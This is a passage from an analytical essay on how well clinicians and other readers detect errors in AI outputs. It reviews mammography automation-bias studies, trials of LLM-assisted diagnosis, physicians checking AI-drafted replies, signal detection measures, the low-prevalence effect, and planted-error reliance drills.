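reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the reader's switch rate) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at the reader's switch rate − reader's actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

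Ruth's reliance loss is zero and her discrimination loss is (90 − 78)/10, or 1.2. She relies on the AI as often as she should, but sometimes on the wrong X-rays. Tom switches on all 30 disagreements, and nobody who does that can score more than 80%. His reliance loss is therefore (90 − 80)/10, or 1, and his discrimination loss is zero.

Tom still gets two more X-rays right than Ruth. If nothing on the X-rays showed whose answer was right, an ideal decision-maker would behave exactly like Tom, because the AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. Schemmer and colleagues likewise say that when AI errors have no recognisable pattern, a reader who wants the best average result should always follow the AI if it is more accurate than the reader, and never if it is less accurate. But a doctor who always follows the AI is not checking anything, so the pipeline makes exactly as many errors as the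 AI.

The loss attributed to a reader therefore depends on how much information the cases contain, which is hard to know. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed published experiments, they set an upper limit by assuming that every outcome could be known from what the participant saw, and confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

In one of these experiments, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from a law school admission test. They suspected that explanations didn't help because seeing them made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even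 an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers. It would therefore be unfair to conclude from such an experiment that people are poor checkers.

A hospital could tell Tom how often the AI is wrong, which might lower his switch rate, but Ruth needs help recognising the X-rays on which the AI tends to fail.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) objects to judging clinical AI mainly by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, because these measures often fail to capture when the AI is useful to clinicians. For example, a suggestion might prompt a physician to order another test, which neither accepts nor rejects the suggestion. The objection is fair for someone deciding whether to buy the software. But when the physician's job is to catch the AI's errors, an evaluator still has to find out how often the physician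 catches them.

### Wrong advice in mammography

Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, 20 of which used novices. Breast radiologists have been given wrong advice in several experiments, so mammography is one of the better fields for studying how professionals respond to it.

The best-known experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in *Radiology* in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which helped establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

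| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment showed that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists. It's less useful for estimating how much harm the suggestions did, because the figures compare different mammograms, some with right suggestions and some with wrong ones, rather than the same mammograms with and without a suggestion. The radiologists may have made some of the errors anyway. The AI was also fictitious, the decisions had no consequences for patients, and the AI's suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a real system's are.

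In a 2026 study in *European Radiology*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The radiologists read them alone, with a real AI, and with the AI plus heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced its output. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category, enough to make them wrong but still plausible.

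When radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision, they followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%), which the researchers called automation bias. When they decided first and then saw the recommendation, they changed a correct first impression to match the altered advice in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%), which the researchers called anchoring-related revision bias. These names can be confusing because Fogliato and colleagues' study of re-arrest predictions, which Guo and colleagues also reanalysed, used "anchoring" for the condition in which participants saw the AI's prediction together with the question. The timing of the advice is therefore a safer guide than the name a study gives the bias.

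The two percentages also measure different things. The 36.1% may include readings in which the radiologist would have chosen the altered category without advice, since the shift was only one category and radiologists often disagree by that much. The 33.9% includes only changes of mind, but it seems to understate how often advice overturned a right answer, because some of the 180 first impressions must have been wrong. If about 86% of them were right, which was the radiologists' unaided accuracy on the unaltered cases, the advice overturned roughly 39% of the right ones, and relative self-reliance was about 61%.

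With heatmaps, both rates fell by about half, to 32 and 31 of 180. The least experienced radiologists improved most, with their rate of automation bias falling from 41.7% to 20.0%, but the most experienced group still went wrong in about one in six altered cases. There are two reasons to be cautious about the improvement. The heatmap session came last, so the radiologists were seeing the same mammograms for the third time. The researchers also altered the recommendation, apparently without altering the heatmap, so a high category next to an unconvincing heatmap would have been a clue that the recommendation was wrong. A real AI error might not provide that clue, because a model that is wrong about a shadow will usually highlight the shadow. The study therefore supports testing heatmaps on an AI's own errors rather than relying on them to halve overreliance.

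Pesapane and colleagues say that their results show how wrong advice affects radiologists and how that effect can change, but do not estimate how often it happens in screening. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and each experience group had two people.

### When the AI misses the cancer

Both of those experiments gave readers an explicit wrong category. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026) included cancers that a commercial AI had actually missed, so it tests errors of omission. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The AI marked any region it scored 10 or higher on a suspicion scale that went up to 100. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was often wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14, marked something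 on 14 normal mammograms, and was right about the other 32.

The AI missed 14 cancers. The median reader found 10 of them (71%) without the AI, but only 5 or 6 (39%) with it.

The readers' miss rate for these cancers, *m* in the earlier formula, was about 29% without the AI and 61% with it. Testing the readers without the AI, even on exactly the cancers that it misses, would have underestimated *m* by about half. The difference can't be explained by the AI missing harder cancers, because the readers saw the same ones both times.

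On the missed cancers, readers also made slightly fewer fixations (moments in which the gaze rests on one spot), at 0.44 per second with the AI and 0.47 without. The lower rate is consistent with a less thorough search, though such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole drop in sensitivity. Readers may also have looked at a tumour, noticed that it had no mark, and decided that it was harmless.

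On the 14 normal mammograms with false AI marks, median specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. A typical reader correctly cleared 3 of the 14 alone and 5 or 6 with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI had placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the AI, and two did with it. Perhaps a low score reassured readers about a shadow that had worried them before.

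Readers may also have recalled fewer patients in the second round for reasons unrelated to the marks, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the design doesn't rule this out. If such a shift explains much of the result, sensitivity should also have fallen somewhat on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, unless the marks offset the shift.

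Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors should prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. This makes sense, but the evidence for it consists of ten readers and 14 falsely marked mammograms, and marks take up readers' time even when dismissed. The median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms without marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

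When an AI marks a place on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at that place again. A language model gives fluent reasons for its diagnosis, and checking the diagnosis may take as much thought as making it from scratch.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether AI training protects physicians from automation bias, in a trial that *NEJM AI* published in 2026. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that the participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Three assessors who didn't know which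 group a physician belonged to scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with some flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

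These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good recommendations. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole 14-point difference comes from the other three cases, where the flawed advice lowered the share of correct first diagnoses by nearly 30 percentage points.

However, the comparison is between bad advice and good advice. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may be help that the physicians missed out on rather than harm that the errors did. A physician who ignored the flawed recommendation and failed on a difficult case alone would lower the group's score just as much as one who believed it. The trial also had no untrained group, so it shows that a 20-hour course isn't sufficient protection, but not whether the course helped. (The same researchers have since run a trial of behavioural nudges against automation bias, *Mitigating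 Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).)

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to measure how often physicians would have made the AI's mistake without seeing it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 13 family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. A diagnostic assistant listened to each conversation and suggested diagnoses. The physician could see the suggestions in 140 consultations, chosen at random. In the other 120, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the physician could not see them.

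When the suggestion was wrong and visible, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the suggestion was wrong and hidden, the first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%), so the 57% figure alone overstates how much physicians relied on the AI. Physicians and AI often made the same mistake independently, or nearly so. The assistant received only what the patient said in answer to the physician's questions, so if the physician didn't ask about the decisive symptom, both lacked the same information.

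On these figures, seeing the wrong suggestion added about 17 percentage points. The confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from −3 to +37 points, so the study is too small to rule out either no effect or a very large one.

The published counts allow the same comparison for right suggestions, if we assume the assistant was right in all the remaining consultations. Physicians' first diagnoses then matched a right suggestion in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) when they could see it and in 47 of 73 (64%) when they couldn't. This rise of about 18 points is almost the same as the rise for wrong suggestions. The numbers are small, so they are only weak evidence that the physicians moved towards the AI about equally whether it was right or wrong.

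The physicians still benefited, because the AI was right more often than it was wrong. They could give up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 75% of consultations with visible suggestions and 65% without. The gain was largest on the most difficult cases, and on the easiest ones physicians did slightly worse with the AI. This pattern is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers classed cases as difficult if physicians had done badly on them without the AI. A case on which unaided physicians were merely unlucky would therefore count as difficult and make the AI look helpful. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

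Both studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. A current model would probably make fewer errors, but physicians would not necessarily be better at noticing them.

A trial in real clinics found less sign of influence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes for patients who had used a chatbot before the visit with notes for patients who hadn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they didn't differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying but only weak evidence about overreliance, because a physician who accepted the chatbot's output only in the few cases where it was wrong would hardly change the notes overall.

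### What readers learn from earlier errors

How much people rely on an AI also depends on what they have seen it do. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, with 577 US adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex ones for others. The study measured reliance by how much participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

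In this experiment, the average bid fell as the number of errors rose, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to lower bids more than failures on hard ones, because it is unsettling when a tool fails at something simple. The average bid was $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could be chance.

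Participants also reacted weakly to how often the tool failed. Someone who cared only about the money and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen should have bid up to $0.45 after one error in ten and $0.25 after five. Bids should therefore have fallen by 20 cents, but they fell by 6. However, participants had to write the instructions themselves, so low bids after one error may reflect doubts about their own skill as much as about the tool.

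If people do adjust to the errors they notice, the frequent errors in the mammography experiments could have made the radiologists warier than they would be at work, apart from any effect of rarity on how well people search. However, the radiologists could only have adjusted to errors they recognised, and many of the altered recommendations evidently went unnoticed. The bids also measure a different decision from the one a radiologist makes. Participants decided whether to use the tool before it had produced anything, whereas a radiologist whose hospital runs the software on every mammogram has to decide whether to believe it in each case.

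## Detecting errors in a finished AI output

A radiologist reading a scan with AI marks on it still has to decide what the scan shows. A physician writing a reply from scratch has to work out what might be causing the symptoms and what the patient needs to know. A physician given a finished AI draft can skip those steps and check only whether the text looks reasonable, which it nearly always does.

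A finished draft also has many places where an error could be. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It cites a figure of 1.47% for the share of sentences in a note that contain invented content. At that rate, a 20-sentence note has about a one in four chance of containing at least one invention, if inventions are spread evenly across notes. The reader doesn't know whether a given note contains one or, if it does, which sentence it is in.

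### What the draft leaves out

Omissions are more common than inventions. In the same review, drafts lost relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript. Of these omissions, 16.7% were serious, meaning they could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 44% of the inventions. But a transcript usually has many more sentences than a note, so more of the serious errors may well be omissions than inventions.

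A reader can check a false statement against the patient's record. An omission leaves no statement to check, so to notice it the reader has to work out independently what the text should contain, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save.

Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians check AI drafts in a simulation study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, describes the four errors. One draft had a typo in the name of a drug, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses, which could all be true, when the child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous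 build-up of acid in the blood.

In PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed two thirds of the errors in AI-generated drafts on average, and only one physician corrected all four. In a survey afterward, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the diabetic emergency. The average implies that about 13 missed each of the other three errors, so the omissions were barely harder to catch than the false statements, though four errors are too few to settle the question. Because every message came with a draft, the study can't show how many of these physicians would have recognised the emergency if they had written the reply themselves.

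### Skill and suspicion

Physicians who miss two thirds of the errors may be unable to tell a wrong draft from a correct one, or they may doubt the wrong drafts but need a lot of evidence before they change anything. To separate these explanations, an evaluator also needs to know what the physicians do with correct drafts.

Suppose a reader checks 200 drafts, 40 of which contain a *planted error*, a mistake the evaluator put there on purpose. The reader flags 18 of the 40 wrong drafts and 16 of the 160 right ones. The catch rate is 45% (so the miss rate *m* is 55%), and the false alarm rate is 10%.

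Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing such results with *signal detection theory*. The theory assumes that every draft arouses some degree of suspicion and that the reader flags it if the suspicion passes a threshold. In the standard version, suspicion follows a bell curve for right drafts and the same curve, shifted upwards, for wrong ones. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is *d′* ("d-prime"), which measures how different right and wrong drafts look to the reader. The *criterion*, *c*, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the reader's threshold. A positive *c* means the reader needs more evidence than a neutral reader would before flagging a draft.

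*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0. Here *z*(45%) is −0.126 and *z*(10%) is −1.282, which gives a *d′* of about 1.16 and a *c* of about 0.70. (Researchers in this field call *d′* "sensitivity". In medical testing, that word means the catch rate.)

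| | Errors caught (of 40) | Right drafts flagged (of 160) | *d′* | *c* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader in the example | 18 | 16 | 1.16 | 0.70 | 81% |
| More suspicious reader | 29 | 45 | 1.18 | −0.01 | 72% |
| More skilled reader | 31 | 16 | 2.04 | 0.26 | 88% |

A stern reminder to be careful might move a reader from the first row to the second, where they catch 11 more errors and raise 29 more false alarms. Reaching the third row requires making errors easier to recognise, such as through better training or more time with the record. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists insufficient attention, motivation and training as reasons people miss the relevant cues.

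Accuracy alone does not show this difference. The suspicious reader has the lowest accuracy in the table but lets through 11 errors, while the first reader lets through 22. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models did the checking, points out that accuracy can change because the checker has become better at telling errors from correct output or because it has become more suspicious, and that these two causes have opposite implications for design. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two systems can lead to equally accurate decisions but shift people's thresholds, and therefore their errors, in different ways.

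With 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for *d′* in the example runs from about 0.7 to 1.6. The calculation assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, which may be wrong, particularly if some errors are glaring and others subtle. A ROC curve based on readers' ratings of suspicion would show whether the widths differ.

### Experts who checked an AI's scores

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports results from real experts that closely resemble the first row of the table. The AI system in the study scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on aspects such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos by themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that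 the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it.

Even with their own scores to compare with the AI's, the experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors, if an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a catch. They also objected to 10% of the correct scores. Together, these rates give a *d′* of about 1.13 and a *c* of about 0.72. The experts caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, so the overall catch rate depends on the sizes of the errors the researchers planted.

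The experts rarely revised their scores. They changed 21% of the 312 ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of the 960 where it was correct. The experts had already given their own scores, so keeping them was usually a good response to a wrong AI score. The similar revision rates therefore don't necessarily mean that noticing an error made no difference. By the paper's count, 17% of the revisions on planted errors, or only about 11 of the 312 ratings, moved away from the right score and towards the false one.

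When a physician reviews a finished draft, the AI's text goes out unless the physician changes it, so a catch rate of 44% lets through more than half of the errors. The same catch rate does little damage when the reader's own answer is the default.

One researcher in this study decided the correct scores after seeing the AI's commentary, which could have biased those scores in the AI's favour. The detection results hardly changed when Dong and colleagues used the experts' unaided scores as the reference standard instead.

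### When errors are rare

Errors were common in both studies. Four of Biro's 18 drafts were wrong, and the EduPanel researchers originally altered 34 of 120 scores. A good AI makes mistakes far less often, and people are worse at finding things that rarely occur, which researchers call the *low-prevalence effect*.

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) made the effect widely known. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Part of the laboratory effect may come from people getting into the habit of pressing the "absent" button too quickly.

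Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working breast screening service miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session, so half of the cases they saw had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though this difference could be due to chance.

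These rates correspond to a *c* of −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, so the radiologists required more evidence when cancers were rare. *d′* was also lower in the clinic (1.37 compared with 1.79), but with only 50 cancers the difference could be chance. Baggage experiments show the same change in criterion. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

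The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that any explanation other than prevalence would need a factor that made radiologists worse when they believed they were doing their real job, and that motivation would make them better. But interruptions and a long list of waiting scans could have that effect. The researchers concede that a clean comparison is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

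Demanding more evidence for rare events is often sensible. If 2% of drafts are wrong and a reader with a *d′* of 1.16 wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible, the best policy is to flag almost nothing, which would catch fewer than 1 in 100 errors. A neutral criterion makes sense at this prevalence only if a missed error is about 49 times as bad as a false alarm, which it may well be when the error is an overlooked diabetic emergency.

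None of these experiments used AI drafts, and reading a text for mistakes is different from searching an image. If the effect carries over, a catch rate measured in a study with many errors will overstate the rate in ordinary work. If the first reader in the table became more cautious by the same amount as Evans's radiologists, the catch rate would fall from 45% to about 29%, and the false alarm rate from 10% to about 4%.

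An AI that makes fewer errors is probably not more dangerous just because readers miss a larger share of rare errors. In Wolfe's experiment, targets became 50 times rarer and the miss rate rose fourfold, so the number of missed targets still fell by more than nine tenths. The case is less clear for kinds of error that almost never occur. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport security. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The miss rate was about nine times higher for the rarest items, which could cancel most of the benefit of their being rarer. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, compares these items to unusual signs of breast cancer,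 which are much rarer than breast cancer itself. Likewise, a physician may see wrong drafts every week but almost never see one that overlooks a blood clot.

### Planting errors in everyday work

If errors are rare, an evaluator who waits for them will learn little about how well readers catch them, but filling a test with errors may inflate the catch rate. Planting a few errors in the reader's ordinary work partly avoids both problems. Airports have long done this with *threat image projection*, software that inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real travellers' bags. If the screener spots the threat, the software immediately reveals that it was fake. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take remedial training, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

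Becker and colleagues also found that such tests change the behaviour they measure. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, which was present in 10% of ordinary trials. The students found more of these rare targets when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback. Some students saw the added trials scattered among the others, all with a target, while the rest saw them in one block, half with a target. False alarms stayed below about 2%, although they rose in earlier experiments with blocks of common targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In later experiments people searched for two letters, and the benefit went mainly to whichever letter appeared more often in the added trials. Eye tracking suggested that people looked at the same number of items but were drawn more to those resembling that letter.

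This helps airports that want screeners to find guns, but it complicates measurement. If a hospital mostly plants wrong drug doses, its physicians may get better at spotting those and raise their test scores while missing as many overlooked emergencies as before. There are also other ways to improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

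*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar tests for people who work with AI. In its main example, doctors review AI drafts of emails to patients, and about one draft in every thousand is given a small but medically important error. If a doctor tries to send that draft, the email system blocks it. The doctor is then told about the mistake and, if the problem is widespread, takes a course. Doctors can suspend the drills in an emergency. The researchers compare the drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff.

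Hunter and colleagues' procedure begins with choosing the errors and assessing the risk of the drill. Afterwards, the investigators check for harm, including anxious staff, doctors who become too sceptical, and doctors who switch to an AI tool that nobody monitors. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

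Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. A drill can't establish overreliance by itself because it includes no unaided answer, but it does measure how often people miss the kind of error it tests. Hunter and colleagues say in a footnote that it tests only whether people can identify mistakes in text that supposedly comes from an AI. A doctor could pass every drill by reporting every draft as wrong, so a hospital also needs to record false alarms. The proposal outlines a trial with about 150 medical students but includes no trial results.

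The designer of such a test has to decide which errors to plant. Hunter and colleagues show that a language model instructed to mislead the user can attribute a heart sound to the wrong disorder. Such instructions produce errors with little effort, but these errors may be easier or harder to catch than the ones the model makes on its own. A mistake that someone edits into a finished draft may also contradict the next sentence, which makes it easier to notice.

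Real errors made by the AI are a better source. (The FDA's warning against choosing test cases by the AI's performance concerns estimates of the AI's own accuracy, whereas *m* depends only on outputs the AI got wrong.) A collection of errors reported by staff is still too easy to detect, since it leaves out every error nobody noticed. To find those errors, experts would have to audit a random sample of outputs thoroughly.

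The catch rate also depends on the mix of errors in the test. Suppose 70% of an AI's errors are omissions, of which readers catch 30%, and the rest are false statements, of which they catch 60%. A test with equal numbers of both gives a catch rate of 45%, but the rate for the AI's actual errors is 39%. The evaluator can correct for this by weighting the results by how often the AI makes each kind of error, provided the test includes every important kind. Dong and colleagues excluded 8 of their 34 planted errors because the experts disagreed about the right answer or would have needed outside knowledge to find the mistake. That makes the test fair to the experts, but real errors of those kinds would still reach a reader.

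Evans and colleagues show how to keep readers blind to which cases are planted without endangering patients. The radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were planted, and none reported recognising one. Each planted case had a fictitious name and number and a plausible history. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal report, so no real patient was recalled because of a test case. Planting an error in a reply to a real patient is riskier, because the system has to stop the message if the physician doesn't, and then make sure that a correct reply goes out.

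### How many planted errors are enough

If a reader catches 300 planted errors out of 300, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the reader's miss rate for such errors is below about 1%. A reader with a true miss rate of 1% would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time. One miss raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and five misses raise it to about 3.5%.

If 2% of the AI's outputs are wrong and the reader misses fewer than 1% of those, then fewer than 2 in 10,000 outputs are wrong and get past the reader. Without planted errors, the evaluator would need about 15,000 outputs to collect 300 errors, and would have to find them first. Planting errors avoids this work, but the planted errors must be as hard to catch as the natural ones.

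The readers in Biro's simulation and in EduPanel fell far short of this standard. If the catch rate is about 45%, a test with 300 planted errors will measure it to within 6 percentage points, and a test with 40 will measure it to within about 15.

These figures treat every planted error as independent, but results from the same person provide less information than results from different people. If 30 physicians see ten errors each and the results for each physician have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 errors provide only about as much information as 107 independent ones. Catching all of them would then put the upper limit on the miss rate at nearly 3%. Showing the same few errors to many readers has a similar drawback, as in EduPanel, where the 312 ratings of planted errors came from only 26 errors.

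Planting errors at a low rate is slow. At Hunter's rate of one in a thousand, a hospital needs 300,000 drafts to plant 300 errors. Thirty physicians who each review 40 drafts a day would review that many in a year of 250 working days. Planting errors in one draft in a hundred would require only 30,000 drafts, but it would raise the share of wrong drafts from 2% to about 3% and might make the physicians more alert than usual.

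At the lower rate, each physician sees only ten planted errors in a year of drills, too few to judge anyone individually. A physician who catches 80% in the long run will catch six or fewer out of ten about one year in eight. One who catches 60% will catch seven or more in more than one year in three. Hunter and colleagues flag a doctor as possibly overreliant after a single missed error, which is very weak evidence about that doctor.

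### Why editing is a poor measure of checking

Planting errors takes a lot of work, whereas software can automatically record how much a clinician changes each draft. Studies of drafted replies often report the edit distance, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. This is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the final text. It doesn't measure whether the clinician caught the important errors. A physician who rewrites the greeting in every message will have a high edit distance but may never have checked the medical advice, while another may prevent an overdose by changing a single digit.

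In Biro's simulation, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each wrong draft without edits, Medical Economics reports, while at least 65% missed the error. So for each error, at least 4 of the 20 physicians edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted edited drafts as checked would have included these drafts.

Clinicians edit AI-drafted notes in varied ways. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at a Californian medical centre. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medication. Some edits look like corrections, such as replacing "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with 500 mg. Others added details that a specialist would want, made a diagnosis sound less certain, or turned long paragraphs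 into lists.

The researchers did not check whether the drafts or the finished notes were correct, so nobody can tell how many of these edits removed an error or how many errors remained. They also selected notes that clinicians had edited. The results show what clinicians want in a note, which is useful for improving the software, but they can't provide a catch rate.

In studies that count errors before and after human review, reviewers sometimes remove most of them. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of notes produced by speech recognition in which review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Such errors may be easier to catch than a language model's, which usually fit the sentence they appear in. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, and a clinician who dictated the note knows what it should contain.

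Many drafts never get a thorough check. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 health professionals at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for documents at least weekly. These regular users said they checked an average of 70% of outputs line by line, and those who trusted the AI more tended to check less. People may well overstate how carefully they check, so the true figure could be lower. Even at 70%, readers who caught 80% of the errors in the drafts they checked line by line and none in the rest would miss 44% of all errors.

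Of the same 56 users, 64% had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient. This figure reflects only the errors that users noticed, and people who check more will notice more, so it doesn't measure the AI's error rate.

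## Aids to checking and outputs the reader cannot judge

An aid to checking, such as an explanation or a warning light, should lower the miss rate *m* without taking too much time or leading readers to spoil too many right outputs. In the earlier example of an AI that makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs, an aid that cuts the miss rate from 60% to 40% stops 40 more errors. But if it makes readers so suspicious that they spoil an extra 0.4% of the right outputs, they add about 40 errors, which cancels the gain. If the aid takes 30 seconds per output, readers also spend an extra 83 hours, or about two hours for each additional error stopped. That much time is worth spending to catch an overlooked emergency, but not to catch a clumsy sentence.

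Overall accuracy hides this trade-off, so an evaluator needs the results for right and wrong outputs separately.

### Judging before seeing the AI output

A reader who writes down an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two, and any disagreement is a reason to look again. Before opening a drafted reply, a physician could note how urgent the message is and what the reply has to mention. This should help most with catching omissions.

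*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which having people decide before seeing the AI's answer reduced overreliance. Dong and colleagues studied teaching experts who also decided first. Wrong AI scores rarely misled them, and when the AI's score was right, they moved towards it in 16% of ratings. The study had no group that saw the AI's scores first, so it can't show how much the order mattered.

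Deciding first does not fully protect readers from bad advice. In the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists who decided first still switched to the altered category in about a third of readings. An early decision can also make good advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions made physicians more accurate if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. But *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a recent trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion.

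The larger cost is time. A physician who composes a full reply before opening the draft has little use for the draft.

### Explanations

An explanation gives the reader something to check. If the AI bases a diagnosis on a mass having a smooth edge, but the scan shows a ragged one, the reader has reason to doubt the diagnosis. But an explanation also makes readers more likely to accept the conclusion, whether or not it is right.

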